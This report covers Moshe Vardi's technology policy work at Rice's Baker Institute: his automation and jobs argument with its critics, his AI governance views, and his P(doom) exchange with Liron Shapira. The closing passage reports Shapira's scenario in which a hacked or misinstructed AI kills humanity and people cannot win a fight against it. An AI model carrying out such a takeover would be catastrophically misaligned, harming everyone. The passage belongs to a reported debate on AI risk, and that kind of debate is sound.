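# Moshe Vardi's technology policy work at Rice University's Baker Institute

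## Vardi's post at the Baker Institute and what he has published there

Moshe Vardi is an Israeli computer scientist who joined the faculty of Rice University in Houston in 1993. He works on automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines draw logical conclusions. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that he has spent almost fifty years "mechanizing reasoning". He is best known for a method that uses mathematical logic and automata theory, the study of abstract machines, to prove that a computer system works correctly. At Rice he holds the Karen Ostrum George chair in computational engineering. From 2008 to June 2017 he was editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the flagship magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the leading professional society in computing. He still writes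 columns for it.

Vardi is also a fellow in science and technology policy at Rice University's Baker Institute for Public Policy, a nonpartisan research institute. He has written and spoken about automation, AI and the governance of technology for well over a decade, mostly in CACM and at other organizations' events. As far as can be confirmed, he has done little of that work through the Baker Institute.

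### The institute and its science policy program

The Baker Institute employs or is affiliated with experts on public policy, and tries to get their findings to officials and the public. It has five research centers and eight programs. The *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists energy, health care, foreign policy and democracy among the institute's subjects. The institute shares its work through publications, videos, podcasts and live broadcasts, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Much of that work addresses specific, practical questions. In autumn 2026, according to Rice University's news office, the institute issued an annual outlook for Mexico, a report on maternal health and Medicaid in Texas, and an analysis of the state's revenues.

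Vardi belongs to the Science and Technology Policy Program, which brings scientists and policymakers together on questions that affect research and its uses. The Baker Institute describes the program's interests as space, science education, social influences on scientists' work, scientific advice to the federal government and public funding of science. The program also has five narrower efforts, on public engagement by scientists, vaccines, research security (protecting research from foreign interference or theft), synthetic biology and biomedical research. Its remit is broad enough to include Vardi's concerns about AI and jobs, but none of the five efforts is about AI or automation. Its recent events have also been on other subjects. In August 2026 it hosted Angela McLean, the British government's chief science adviser, for a talk on science advice, and in October it held a "science cafe"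 where graduate students explained their work in synthetic biology.

It is less clear what a fellow with a full-time Rice professorship does at the Baker Institute. In November 2024 the institute listed Vardi as "Fellow, Science and Technology Policy", followed by his Rice titles, so the fellowship is in addition to his professorship. The same list gave several other Rice professors, among them a political scientist, a biologist and the computer scientist Dan Wallach, the title "Baker Institute Rice Faculty Scholar". Unlike theirs, Vardi's title names a specific program, but the program's public description assigns him no particular duties or projects.

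### His titles, and his other jobs at Rice

The earliest dated evidence of Vardi's fellowship is Academia Europaea's biography, *Moshe Y. Vardi*, last revised on 16 October 2024. It lists him as the Baker Institute's fellow for science and technology policy, as does the institute's own list from a month later. In May 2025 the institute introduced him on a podcast as a "Baker Institute fellow", and in June 2026 the program's website still gave his full title.

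The Baker Institute's individual profile of Vardi, in a copy archived in November 2025, conflicts with the other documents by listing him as a "Baker Institute Rice Faculty Scholar". The profile was probably out of date, since otherwise he would have lost the fellowship during 2025 and regained it by the following summer. It lists six honorary doctorates and over 600 papers, whereas *Moshe Vardi stands up and shouts* (Phelan, 2024), a student newspaper profile from January 2024, lists seven doctorates, and the Academia Europaea biography lists more than 750 papers. "Rice Faculty Scholar" is therefore probably his older title. None of these documents gives a date of appointment to either position, but he was a fellow by October 2024.

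Vardi did some of his work at Rice in posts outside the Baker Institute, and that work is easily credited to the institute by mistake. For years he directed the Ken Kennedy Institute for Information Technology, a separate research institute at Rice. He already held that job when Boyd (2011), in *Rice’s Moshe Vardi honored as Distinguished Service Professor*, reported his promotion to one of the university's most prestigious faculty ranks. He still held it when Rice promoted him again, to University Professor, effective 1 January 2019. According to Rice University's *Computer scientist Vardi named University Professor*, that title lets its holder teach in any department, and only seven people had received it before him. A later biography in the University of Toronto's seminar announcement, *How to be an ethical computer scientist*, describes the directorship as a past post.

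Vardi's other post is leading Rice's Technology, Culture and Society Initiative. The university's provost announced it in January 2019, though Phelan dates its founding to 2018. In Rice University's *Vardi leading new initiative on technology, culture and society*, Vardi gave it three tasks: research on how technology affects society, public outreach, and teaching. The initiative was campuswide, and Vardi referred people to the Ken Kennedy Institute's website for more information. He said that where the research found harm, the initiative would work with the Baker Institute and Rice's Kinder Institute for Urban Research to examine policies that might address it. Kirstin Matthews of the Baker Institute sat on the advisory board. This planned cooperation is the earliest clear link between the Baker Institute and Vardi's work on technology and society, but it does not show that the institute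 published anything as a result.

### How he came to policy

Vardi says he got into policy through an argument about offshoring to India. In the early 2000s, when American companies had begun sending programming work abroad, he sat on the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic departments and laboratories in the field. The board discussed whether the US software industry had a future. Vardi told Shapira that he wanted the facts established before anyone made policy. "No good deed goes unpunished," he said, because he then had to chair the study.

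ACM commissioned this study, though a listener could easily take it for a CRA one. In *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*, an editorial in Communications of the ACM (CACM) from about 2010, Vardi writes that ACM's governing council set up the task force in 2004 and that he and Frank Mayadas chaired it together. CRA, whose board Vardi sat on, also credited ACM in *ACM Job Study* (2006), when the report came out. The task force's 30 volunteers came from eight countries, according to CACM, and included social scientists as well as computer scientists.

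Its report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, edited by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, appeared in February 2006. The editors estimated that the United States was losing about 2 to 3 percent of its information technology (IT) jobs to offshoring each year. They thought this was small compared with the number of jobs the American economy creates and destroys annually. Federal statistics showed more IT jobs in the country than at the height of the dot-com boom, despite five years of growing offshoring. Some forecasts held that 12 to 14 million American jobs were vulnerable over 15 years, which the editors treated as an upper limit. They also warned that almost all such estimates came from consulting firms. That warning applies equally to reassuring estimates, so the federal employment count is the strongest part of the report's case.

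Aspray and his co-editors also warned in the 2006 report that offshoring would increase and that competition would reach skilled work, including computing research. A country could gain from trade while particular workers and towns lost, and programs to help the losers would be expensive and politically difficult. The editors wanted governments to invest in education and innovation. They advised individuals to keep their skills current and to choose occupations "less likely to be automated or sent to a low-wage country".

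Vardi later summed up the report's conclusion to Shapira as "nothing to fear but fear itself". His 2010 editorial is more careful and is the better guide to the report. In it, he found no evidence that offshoring had measurably changed total IT employment in rich countries, and he noted that American employment and wages in the field had recovered by 2005 from the dot-com crash. But he refused to say whether offshoring was good or bad without first asking for whom, and he insisted that governments keep watching jobs and wages. In the interview, he also drew a comparison with the present, saying that people once feared that Indians would write all the software and now fear that AI will.

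Because of his work on the study, ACM asked Vardi to take on CACM, which had lost much of its readership among computer scientists. In *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM*, he dates the start of the job to January 2007 and the relaunch of the magazine to July 2008. That is why he counts ten years as editor, while Rice University (2017) and CRA date the post from 2008. He stepped down on 30 June 2017, when circulation was close to 100,000, and Andrew Chien succeeded him the next day.

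His main change as editor was to have an editorial board of about a hundred volunteers look for topics and writers, instead of relying on what authors submitted. He argued that the magazine had narrowed because authors decide where to submit by looking at what a publication has already printed, so a slant toward one specialty reinforces itself.

Vardi's duty to write editorials as editor of CACM was important to his policy work. He told Shapira that it made him start thinking about computing in society, which has since become one of the main subjects of his public writing. He had been writing for the computing profession in CACM for about sixteen years by the time of the first dated reference to his Baker Institute fellowship.

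### What the institute has published

The only item by or with Vardi confirmed as the Baker Institute's own production is *America's AI Strategy Is Falling Short* (2025), an episode of its weekly policy podcast, *Baker Briefing*. In the episode, recorded before a live audience, Vardi discussed American AI policy and competition with China. The table also includes the three written pieces that the institute has listed on his profile or in the episode notes.

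| Item | Date | Format | Publisher | Where the institute lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "America's AI Strategy Is Falling Short" | Recorded 17 April 2025, released 5 May 2025 | Podcast with live audience | Baker Institute | Its podcast feed |
| "Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!" | 2025 (volume 68, number 5) | Column | CACM | Notes to the episode |
| "What Do Computing and Economics Have to Say to Each Other?" | 15 February 2024 | Column | CACM | Vardi's profile |
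| "Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!" | 21 December 2023 | Column | CACM | Vardi's profile |

Both publications on the archived profile are CACM columns, which the institute lists under "External Publications". They show what Vardi was writing about while he was affiliated with the institute, but they are not Baker Institute research.

The institute gave Vardi an audience for an argument he was already making in print elsewhere. The only further reading listed in the notes for his podcast episode is the CACM column. By contrast, the reading list for the health economist Vivian Ho's episode on hospital prices that spring included two papers that the institute had published, and the tax specialist John Diamond came on the program in July to discuss his own analysis of the federal budget bill.

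Vardi appears in one of the May to September 2025 episodes in the Baker Institute's *Baker Briefing* feed. A September recording about AI in higher education, a subject close to his concerns, instead featured Rice's provost, a University of Houston administrator and a Rice writing lecturer.

No op-ed, policy brief or legislative testimony by Vardi under the Baker Institute's name has come to light, but some may exist. The profile shows only recent publications, and its biography was out of date. The institute also holds panels and live broadcasts, and he may well have taken part in some that left little written record. Phelan mentions several opinion pieces by Vardi in the *Rice Thresher*, the student newspaper, including criticism of the university's return to campus during the COVID-19 pandemic, and an essay on antisemitism at Rice that the *Houston Chronicle* republished. Those pieces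 were about the university, and he published them without the institute.

His public events on technology also had other hosts. In December 2017, Rice University and the Computing Research Association ran a summit on technology and jobs in Washington, where Vardi gave the opening address (Rice University, 2017). Rice's computer science department, engineering school and Ken Kennedy Institute hosted the lecture described in Rice University's *Technology is driving the future, but who is doing the steering?* (2019).

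Vardi is not the only Baker Institute expert who comments on AI. In 2026, after President Donald Trump ordered government oversight of advanced AI models before their wider release, Rice's press office sent journalists a list titled *Rice experts available to discuss new federal oversight of advanced AI systems*. The Baker Institute expert on it was Kenneth Evans, a fellow in science, technology and innovation policy. The press office offered him as a source on the history of federal oversight, national security and the order's consequences for open-source research. Vardi was not on the list, but press offices compile such lists quickly and based on who is available, so his absence may mean very little.

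## Automation and jobs: Vardi's argument and where he made it

Vardi's argument about automation rests mostly on American economic statistics. He holds that machines have already taken millions of factory jobs, that many of the people who lost them never found work as good, and that AI will do the same to drivers and office workers. He made the case most often between late 2015 and 2017. In 2023 he recalled that AI and jobs had been his most requested topics in the late 2010s (Rice University, *Rice U. experts available to discuss new report on job loss predictions*).

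### From the factory to the office

Vardi (2016) wrote in *Will robots take our jobs?* that American factory output was then at a record high, while factory employment was lower than in the late 1940s. The article appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, and the World Economic Forum republished it. The mathematics magazine Plus (2016) adapted a lecture in which he charted output and jobs from 1950 to 2010. Output rose over the period, but employment began to fall around 1980. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, put the loss at 8 million manufacturing jobs over thirty years.

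Output and jobs can move in opposite directions because employment equals output divided by output per worker. Suppose a factory's output rises 10 percent and its output per worker rises 30 percent. The factory then makes more goods with about 15 percent fewer people (1.10 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.85). If output had also risen 30 percent, the factory would have kept all its workers. Higher productivity cuts jobs only when sales grow more slowly than productivity.

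Vardi then turns to labor-force participation, the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. The American rate had been falling since the late 1990s and stood at 62 percent in September 2016, according to Rice University's *Is Labor Day an endangered holiday?* (2016). He preferred this measure because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking. His slides from January 2017 chart men's participation separately, and he told Kumar that one in five working-class men aged 25 to 54 without a college education was not working.

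That last figure is better evidence than the overall rate. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), a blogger's review of the research, explains that women entering the workforce long hid the fact that men were leaving it, and that much of the decline in men's participation comes from baby boomers retiring. Few men retire before 55, so Vardi's figure suggests another cause, although it does not show that the cause is automation.

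Vardi next turned to incomes, borrowing the idea of "decoupling" from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. From 1953 until about the 1980s, American GDP, productivity, employment and household income rose together. After that, productivity and GDP kept growing while median household income and private employment flattened. Vardi added that the wages of ordinary private-sector employees had stagnated since the late 1960s. That stagnation began more than a decade before factory employment turned down, so factory automation can explain only part of it.

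He admitted in the same article that economists agree on data more easily than on causes, and he named globalization, deregulation and weaker unions as other possible causes. His main evidence for blaming technology was a 2014 poll of leading academic economists, in which only a plurality, 43 percent, agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, while 28 percent disagreed. He was less cautious a year later, when he wrote in the abstract of a lecture he was giving at several universities that technology "has been hurting working Americans for the past 40 years" (Vardi, 2017, *Humans, Machines, and Work*).

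AI matters to Vardi's argument because it extends automation beyond routine factory work to driving, legal writing, financial services and administration. His favorite example was driving. In *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work* (Zillman 2016), he said that about 10 percent of American jobs involve operating a vehicle and that he expected most of them to disappear within 25 years. Kumar puts the number at 15 million jobs, many in places that depend on them.

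Vardi expected jobs in the middle of the skill and pay range to be automated first, because the most skilled jobs were still too difficult for machines and the worst-paid were too cheap to be worth automating. Economists call this job polarization. Kumar describes its effect on factory workers. Many manufacturing jobs paid $25 an hour with benefits, while the service jobs that displaced workers took often paid $12 without them.

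### The talks, articles and conferences

| Date | Item | Host or publisher | Baker Institute's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2012 | "The consequences of machine intelligence" | *The Atlantic* | None listed |
| December 2015 | Lecture at the Ada Lovelace Symposium | University of Oxford | None listed |
| 14 February 2016 | "Smart Robots and Their Impact on Society" | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | None listed |
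| 6 April 2016 | "Are robots taking our jobs?" | The Conversation | None listed |
| 25 May 2016 | "Jobs. Driving. And machines that can learn." | *Houston Chronicle* | None listed |
| 5–6 December 2016 | "Humans, Machines and the Future of Work" | Rice University's De Lange Conference | None listed |
| 12 December 2017 | Summit on Technology and Jobs | Rice University and the CRA | Listed sponsor |

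Vardi's talk at the AAAS annual meeting in Washington drew the most press. He expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years, according to Rice's announcement, which appeared in ScienceBlog's *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?*. He also asked whether the world economy could adapt to more than 50 percent unemployment, though he did not forecast that figure. Santini (2016) reported in *Intelligent robots threaten millions of jobs* that Vardi said no profession was safe but some need for human work would always remain.

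In December 2016 he organized and chaired a two-day conference at Rice on how information technology would affect work over the next 25 years. The university's De Lange Conference Fund provided most of the money, and the Computing Research Association (CRA) was a co-sponsor, according to the CRA's *De Lange Conference on Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (2016). Rice's Scientia Institute, a faculty group separate from the Baker Institute, runs the conference series.

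The 2017 summit in Washington was aimed at policymakers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, recommended a $69,000 grant for it. Vardi had first proposed the summit for 2016 and postponed it twice because of the political climate. In his January 2017 slides, *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work*, he asked whether people now widely accepted that automation was hurting workers. If they did, the summit could concentrate on policy. The final program covered the problem in the morning and responses, such as lifelong learning and help for vulnerable communities, in the afternoon.

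This summit is the only one of the seven items with a documented Baker Institute role. Rice described itself and the Computing Research Association (CRA) as joint hosts, while the CRA called itself the host. The CRA's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) lists Rice among 13 sponsors and names the Baker Institute alongside the university's Kennedy, Kinder and Scientia institutes. The CRA did not specify what each contributed. Its agenda lists no speaker under the Baker Institute's name and identifies Vardi only as "Rice University".

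### Trade, new jobs and Vardi's replies

Several economists Vardi invited to the De Lange conference disagreed with him there. Frank Levy of MIT pointed out that trade with China and technology were affecting many of the same occupations, including assembly-line work, accounting and call centers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Who Decides the Future of Work?*. Lawrence Mishel, then president of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, said that technology had "had little to do with wage stagnation".

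Mishel's institute, the Economic Policy Institute, later used two economists' estimates of American job losses in the 2000s to compare the effects of trade and robots. It found that Chinese imports had eliminated roughly four times as many jobs as robots, which had eliminated about 40,000 a year. Robots are only one kind of automation, so this comparison could understate automation's total effect. But the same estimates linked other investment in information technology to job growth or to no change.

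The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made a different argument against the output figures. It found that manufacturing productivity growth did not speed up, since it was 3.4 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 3.1 percent a year from 1972 to 2018. Output growth fell from 4.2 percent a year before 1972 to 3.0 percent between 1972 and 2000, and to 1.3 percent after that. Subtracting productivity growth from output growth implies that employment rose about 0.8 percent a year before 1972, barely changed from 1972 to 2000, and then fell about 1.8 percent a year. On these numbers, jobs disappeared after 2000 because factory output grew too slowly to offset a normal rate of productivity growth. Import competition is one plausible reason for the slow growth.

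Vardi rejected trade as the explanation for lost American factory jobs two days after Donald Trump's election in November 2016. "American factory workers aren't out of work because Chinese labor is cheap," he said in Rice University's *Robotic technology could hamper Trump's plan to add jobs* (2016). He argued that American factories were making more than ever with robots and that Chinese factories were automating too. In the lecture that Plus adapted, he showed that Chinese manufacturing employment was also falling.

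This reply is too strong. China can automate its factories and still take sales from American ones, and output can reach a record and still be much lower than it would have been without imports. Automation probably did reduce factory employment, but the evidence does not support Vardi's dismissal of trade.

The other objection is that new work has always replaced old work. At the conference, the economic historian Joel Mokyr said that evidence of long-term unemployment caused by technology was "non-existent". The World Economic Forum's *Why US workers shouldn't fear a robot taking their job* (2016) made the same case with current figures. Manufacturing employment had fallen from 13 million in 1950 to 9 million, while the value of output rose 75 percent. But unemployment was only 4.9 percent because the displaced workers had found jobs elsewhere.

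Vardi thought that the unemployment rate hid people who had given up looking for work. He also cited an Oxford study which found that only 0.5 percent of American workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed in 2000. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it leaves out new kinds of jobs in old industries, such as data analysts at banks.

His most important answer was that past experience might not apply to machines that can outperform people at almost everything. Someone watching water heat on a stove, he wrote, would expect it to keep getting hotter, but eventually it boils. He also imagined two horses in the early twentieth century discussing whether cars would create new jobs for horses. Horse employment peaked in 1915. The comparison holds only if people, like horses, run out of useful things they do better or more cheaply than machines. Vardi expects that to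 happen eventually, but statistics from before 2016 could not show that it will.

### The white-collar forecast

In March 2026 Vardi told Shapira that the next wave of automation would hit "low-skill white-collar jobs". He said automation had already hit blue-collar workers because American manufacturers had moved from cheap goods such as sneakers to jet engines and cars, whose capital-intensive production was worth automating. He gave no date for the next wave. He was willing to bet against AI matching human intelligence by 2030, but not against it doing so by 2050. His timetable had hardly changed since 2016, when he expected machines to do almost any job within 30 years.

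Vardi has predicted poorly which jobs automation would take first. In November 2016 he said that self-driving vehicles and self-service retail technology stood to displace millions more workers over the next decade. Yet the first regular driverless long-haul truck routes, between Dallas and Houston, began only in May 2025, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *First Driverless Semis Have Started Running Regular Longhaul Routes*. In October 2026, Vardi acknowledged in *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence"), an interview for an Israeli science website (Blizovsky, 2026), that he had been wrong to expect drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Young researchers in mathematical fields were already asking him what place they would have, and he advises them to be flexible and nimble.

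The labor-market evidence so far gives his newer forecast limited support. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, used federal data to compare workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with its model, Claude, to workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that unemployment had not risen faster in the exposed group. The national rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Vardi's usual objection to unemployment figures is weaker here, because McCrory also found that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but McCrory was contradicting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has repeatedly predicted heavy job losses.

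Stanford researchers have found more reason for concern about young workers. In August 2026 they updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of AI's effects on employment. The economist Brynjolfsson, a co-author whose work on decoupling Vardi had cited ten years earlier, said there was still "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range, but he described the effects on entry-level jobs as "real, persistent and widening".

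That fits Vardi's forecast only in part, because entry-level jobs can be in skilled occupations, as a junior programmer's is. Firms may also keep people whose tasks AI can partly do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) gives the example of radiologists, who remain in short supply ten years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged hospitals to stop training them. AI now helps read scans, but radiologists also weigh patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports. Routine clerical jobs may be less protected, and it is too early to rule out the wave Vardi expects.

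Unemployment worries him for more than economic reasons. "I believe that work is essential to human well-being," he said before the AAAS talk. He has mentioned a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but money alone would not address this concern. He told Shapira that women without paid jobs usually care for someone, whereas prime-age men without jobs often play video games. He calls it naive to expect the unemployed to become poets and artists. In Abrams's *A World Without Work*, he compared a society without work to ancient Rome, where slaves did the work and the state supplied grain and entertainment. He also fears the political effects, since blue-collar job losses have already produced deep resentment in the United States and white-collar losses could add to it.

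### The Baker Institute's 2025 symposium on work

In 2025, the Baker Institute's Center for the U.S. and Mexico held a symposium called "The Future(s) of Work", the first event in a series on AI and relations between the two countries. Academics, officials and business leaders discussed how automation would affect workers on both sides of the border. They recommended research on AI and Latin American labor markets, more educational exchanges, and regulatory "sandboxes", in which governments try out rules on a small scale.

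Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work* does not list Vardi among the organizers or participants, though he may have attended. The lead researcher was Rodrigo Ferreira, another Rice computer scientist affiliated with the Baker Institute.

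## AI governance: the 2025 Baker Institute podcast and Vardi's later statements

Vardi thinks the companies that build AI have too much control over it and the public has too little. Since 2023 his policy work has focused more on who should decide what AI is for than on forecasting job losses.

### The podcast and the case for university research

The spring 2025 *Baker Briefing* episode *America's AI Strategy Is Falling Short* covered the ethical and strategic choices the United States faces on AI as it competes with China. According to the Baker Institute's notes, it also covered the unintended consequences of "outsourcing our thinking to machines". The notes do not include what Vardi said on either subject, and the institute, rather than Vardi, may have chosen the title.

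In an interview with Shapira, Vardi said that he never writes with AI because he usually starts a one-page op-ed with only a general idea and discovers what he thinks as he writes. He fears "cognitive deskilling", the loss of mental abilities through disuse, especially among young people who may never learn to think hard. In another interview, *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (Vardi and Steffen, 2024), he compared ChatGPT to a wheelchair offered to a healthy person everywhere they go. Someone who always accepted it would eventually be unable to walk.

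Vardi doubts that people will be free to refuse AI. He held out against smartphones until he could no longer manage without one, and AI may become just as hard to avoid. He also thinks industries like to present using such technologies as a personal choice because that helps them avoid regulation. These views are reasonable but not yet established, since they rest on analogy and his own habits.

The column the institute recommended with the episode, *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!*, is about university research funding. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced it would pay no more than 15 percent on top of a grant for indirect costs such as utilities and administration, but courts suspended the limit. The Trump administration was also reportedly considering cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $9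 billion a year to between $3 billion and $4 billion. Computing would suffer more than most fields because the NSF pays for nearly 80 percent of fundamental computing research at American institutions.

University computing was already short of money. Research-intensive departments had increased their faculty by about 60 percent since 2010, while the NSF's budget seemed to have stayed flat after inflation. If computing's share of that budget did not change, NSF funding per professor fell by more than a third (1 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.63).

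Vardi argues that technology companies depend on universities for ideas and people, even though Google's DeepMind laboratory alone spends about $2 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for the NSF's computing directorate. Industry produced the current wave of generative AI almost by itself, but it built on 70 years of academic work on neural networks. He also cites a chart of eight technologies that each became worth more than $1 billion, of which only relational databases clearly began in industry. Of the 1,883 people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2023, 870 went to work in industry.

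The doctorates are his best evidence, because companies would find it hard to replace that training. The chart is weaker evidence because it shows only that university research usually came first, and companies might have made some of the same discoveries later.

Vardi addressed the column to the heads of the big technology companies because he doubted that Elon Musk, then advising President Trump on cutting government spending, would read it or change his mind. CACM took the argument further later that year in a series on federal research funding, *Special Issue* (2025). Vardi wrote one of its articles, "Keeping the Dream Alive", with three others, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so at least one senior figure in Big Tech did speak up.

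On the podcast, Vardi discussed competition with China and the effect of AI on people's thinking, neither of which is in the column. The podcast also reached listeners outside the computing profession, whereas most CACM readers work in the field and many depend on the funding he was defending.

### The harm computing has done, and the limits of markets

Vardi criticizes his own profession much more harshly in *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, from December 2023. His first example is hate speech. After buying Twitter, Musk promised that its commitment to content moderation was unchanged, and the same day he fired most of the moderation team. Amnesty International found that Facebook's algorithms had actively spread anti-Rohingya content in Myanmar, where the army and armed locals massacred Rohingya Muslims in 2017. Amnesty also accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of ignoring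 warnings while it profited from the extra user activity.

His other main example is the mental health of young Americans. The suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, Facebook's iPhone app followed a year later, and Vardi asks whether the timing is a coincidence.

It could be, since many other things changed in that decade, and Vardi acknowledges in the column that several factors may have contributed. He was less careful in the interview with Steffen, where he called smartphones and social media the only credible explanation. The documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021 are better evidence. In one, staff wrote that the company made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. This is evidence that the company caused harm and knew about it, but it does not explain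 the rise in suicides.

Vardi traces these failures to an obsession with efficiency. Engineers removed every delay and obstacle for users, companies released products before considering the consequences, and a few very large firms came to dominate the industry. He writes that computing professionals used to see themselves as the rebels in *Star Wars* but have turned out to be the Empire, and he wants them to admit their part in these failures.

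Efficiency is also central to Vardi's criticism of economics. CACM's tagline for his February 2024 column, *What Do Computing and Economics Have to Say to Each Other?*, appears to be "Computing is huge! Pay attention to optimistic economists." Vardi himself is not very optimistic about markets. He had explained his objections at greater length in a July 2020 column that offered the internet as a lesson for economists. The internet's designers included spare capacity, which looks wasteful but helps the network keep working when part of it fails.

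He also draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. The "price of anarchy" measures how much a group loses when its members each do what is best for themselves. Suppose 100 drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so it takes 60 minutes if all 100 use it and less if fewer do. No driver can do better by choosing the wide road, so they all take the narrow one and spend 60 minutes each.

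If a planner sent half of them to the wide road, those 50 would still need 60 minutes, but the other 50 would need only 30. The average would fall to 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off. The price of anarchy here is 60 ÷ 45, or about 1.33.

In a later column, *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi wrote that the belief that free markets always serve the public good "has no theoretical basis". He is right that theory does not show they always do. Economists can prove that competitive markets are efficient, but only under conditions such as the absence of pollution and other harm to outsiders. Climate change, his own example, violates that condition. The theory does not prove that a government would do better, because real officials often do not know the best arrangement.

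### Regulation, liability and corporate power

Vardi nonetheless prefers regulation to leaving companies alone. In January 2019 he wrote in CACM that computing had a public policy crisis, not an ethics crisis. He conceded that regulation discourages some innovation but said that was its purpose. He added that car regulations had also encouraged innovation, making cars safer and more fuel-efficient. The title of the later column indicates that he came to think he had been wrong to dismiss ethics. In that column, he asks people who work for Big Tech to consider how their jobs balance their own interests against the public's.

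Vardi's most specific legal proposal is to nullify click-through contracts, the agreements that people accept with a click before using a product. He made it in a CACM column that the Baker Institute republished on its website as *To Regulate Tech, Nullify Click-Through Contracts*. Vardi observes that he can buy a car by paying and signing the title forms, but must accept a 15,000-word agreement to get a laptop. He writes that life online probably needs new laws, and that elected legislatures should make them, not technology companies through their licenses.

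He repeated the point to Shapira in March 2026, saying that AI companies face "no regulation, no liability", especially in the United States, because everyone has signed contracts that waive liability. He exaggerates, since a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and he had reported in 2023 that dozens of American states were suing Meta over young people's mental health. Trump's 2026 order for government oversight of advanced models is also at least a start on regulation. But the contracts make it harder for ordinary users to sue, which is the problem his proposal addresses.

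Vardi told Steffen that any agency regulating AI should include lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because technologists do not understand enough about society. He wanted laws that anticipate risks, as governments had made for nuclear weapons and energy, and he wanted the industry to slow down. He wants a better balance between market and state, but he does not want the state to run the economy, and he called communism a disaster.

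This distrust of corporations also explains his impatience with stories about rogue AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine, built to make paperclips, that destroys humanity to make more of them. Vardi told Shapira that something similar is "already happening". Large corporations combine the intelligence of thousands of people, do things no individual could do, and pursue profit the way Bostrom's machine pursues paperclips. He said society has found no way to restrain them.

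Vardi's comparison is useful but incomplete, and it helps the people he is arguing against. Corporations depend on people who can quit, refuse or leak documents, as Haugen did, but an AI system might not. If society cannot restrain corporations, it has less reason to be confident that it can restrain more capable machines.

Vardi signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Shapira that he signs such statements without necessarily agreeing with every line. His main reason was that society needs some control over a technology that companies are developing for profit, often with public subsidies.

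That is an odd reason to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction that does not mention corporations or liability. Vardi's signature should not count toward an estimate of how many experts expect extinction. He could still sign it without contradicting himself, because extinction might deserve priority even if it is unlikely.

### "Doomed" and "screwed"

Shapira asked Vardi for his "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Vardi objected that doom has no clear definition. When Shapira defined it as AI killing everyone, or nearly everyone, by 2050, Vardi called this very unlikely and agreed to "less than one percent", adding that such numbers come out of thin air. He put the chance of being "screwed" at about 50 percent.

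Vardi uses "screwed" to mean that people survive but live worse. He has long warned about mass unemployment and political resentment, and he also worries that people will stop thinking for themselves and replace difficult friendships with virtual companions that never argue. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different outcomes. But he gave no test for when society would count as screwed, so nobody could later check whether his 50 percent estimate was right.

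Despite the low figure, Vardi is not an optimist about humanity. He preferred to ask whether humanity would still exist in a thousand years, and pointed out that an economy growing 2.1 percent a year for that long would end up about a billion times its present size (1.021^1000 ≈ 1.06 × 10^9), which the planet could not supply. He said that people are doomed, with or without AI, unless they learn to live in equilibrium with nature.

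Vardi put the chance of extinction below 1 percent but did not say how far below. His own example shows why that matters. He said he would drive from Houston to Austin for $10,000 if the chance of dying were one in a million, but not if it were 1 percent. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.5 percent chance of extinction would mean 40 million expected deaths, which few governments would ignore.

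Shapira puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 50 percent. He starts from the claim that a machine can in principle do anything a human brain can, just as jets outdo birds once engineers understand flight. Vardi agrees with that claim. Shapira expects AI to surpass the brain in every economically useful way by about 2030. He is a software engineer and already finds Anthropic's coding tool better than a human at most of his work. Developers could run millions of such systems at once, in what Dario Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and make them more intelligent still. Shapira does not see how humanity would win a fight against them.

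He then separates whether AI could kill everyone from whether it would try. It could try without hating people, because a hacker could break into the data center and order it to kill all humans, or someone could give it a disastrous instruction by accident. Shapira argued that few people attack the most dangerous targets today because hacking them is hard and the few who can would rather make money and stay out of jail. That protection would weaken if AI gave everyone else the same skill.

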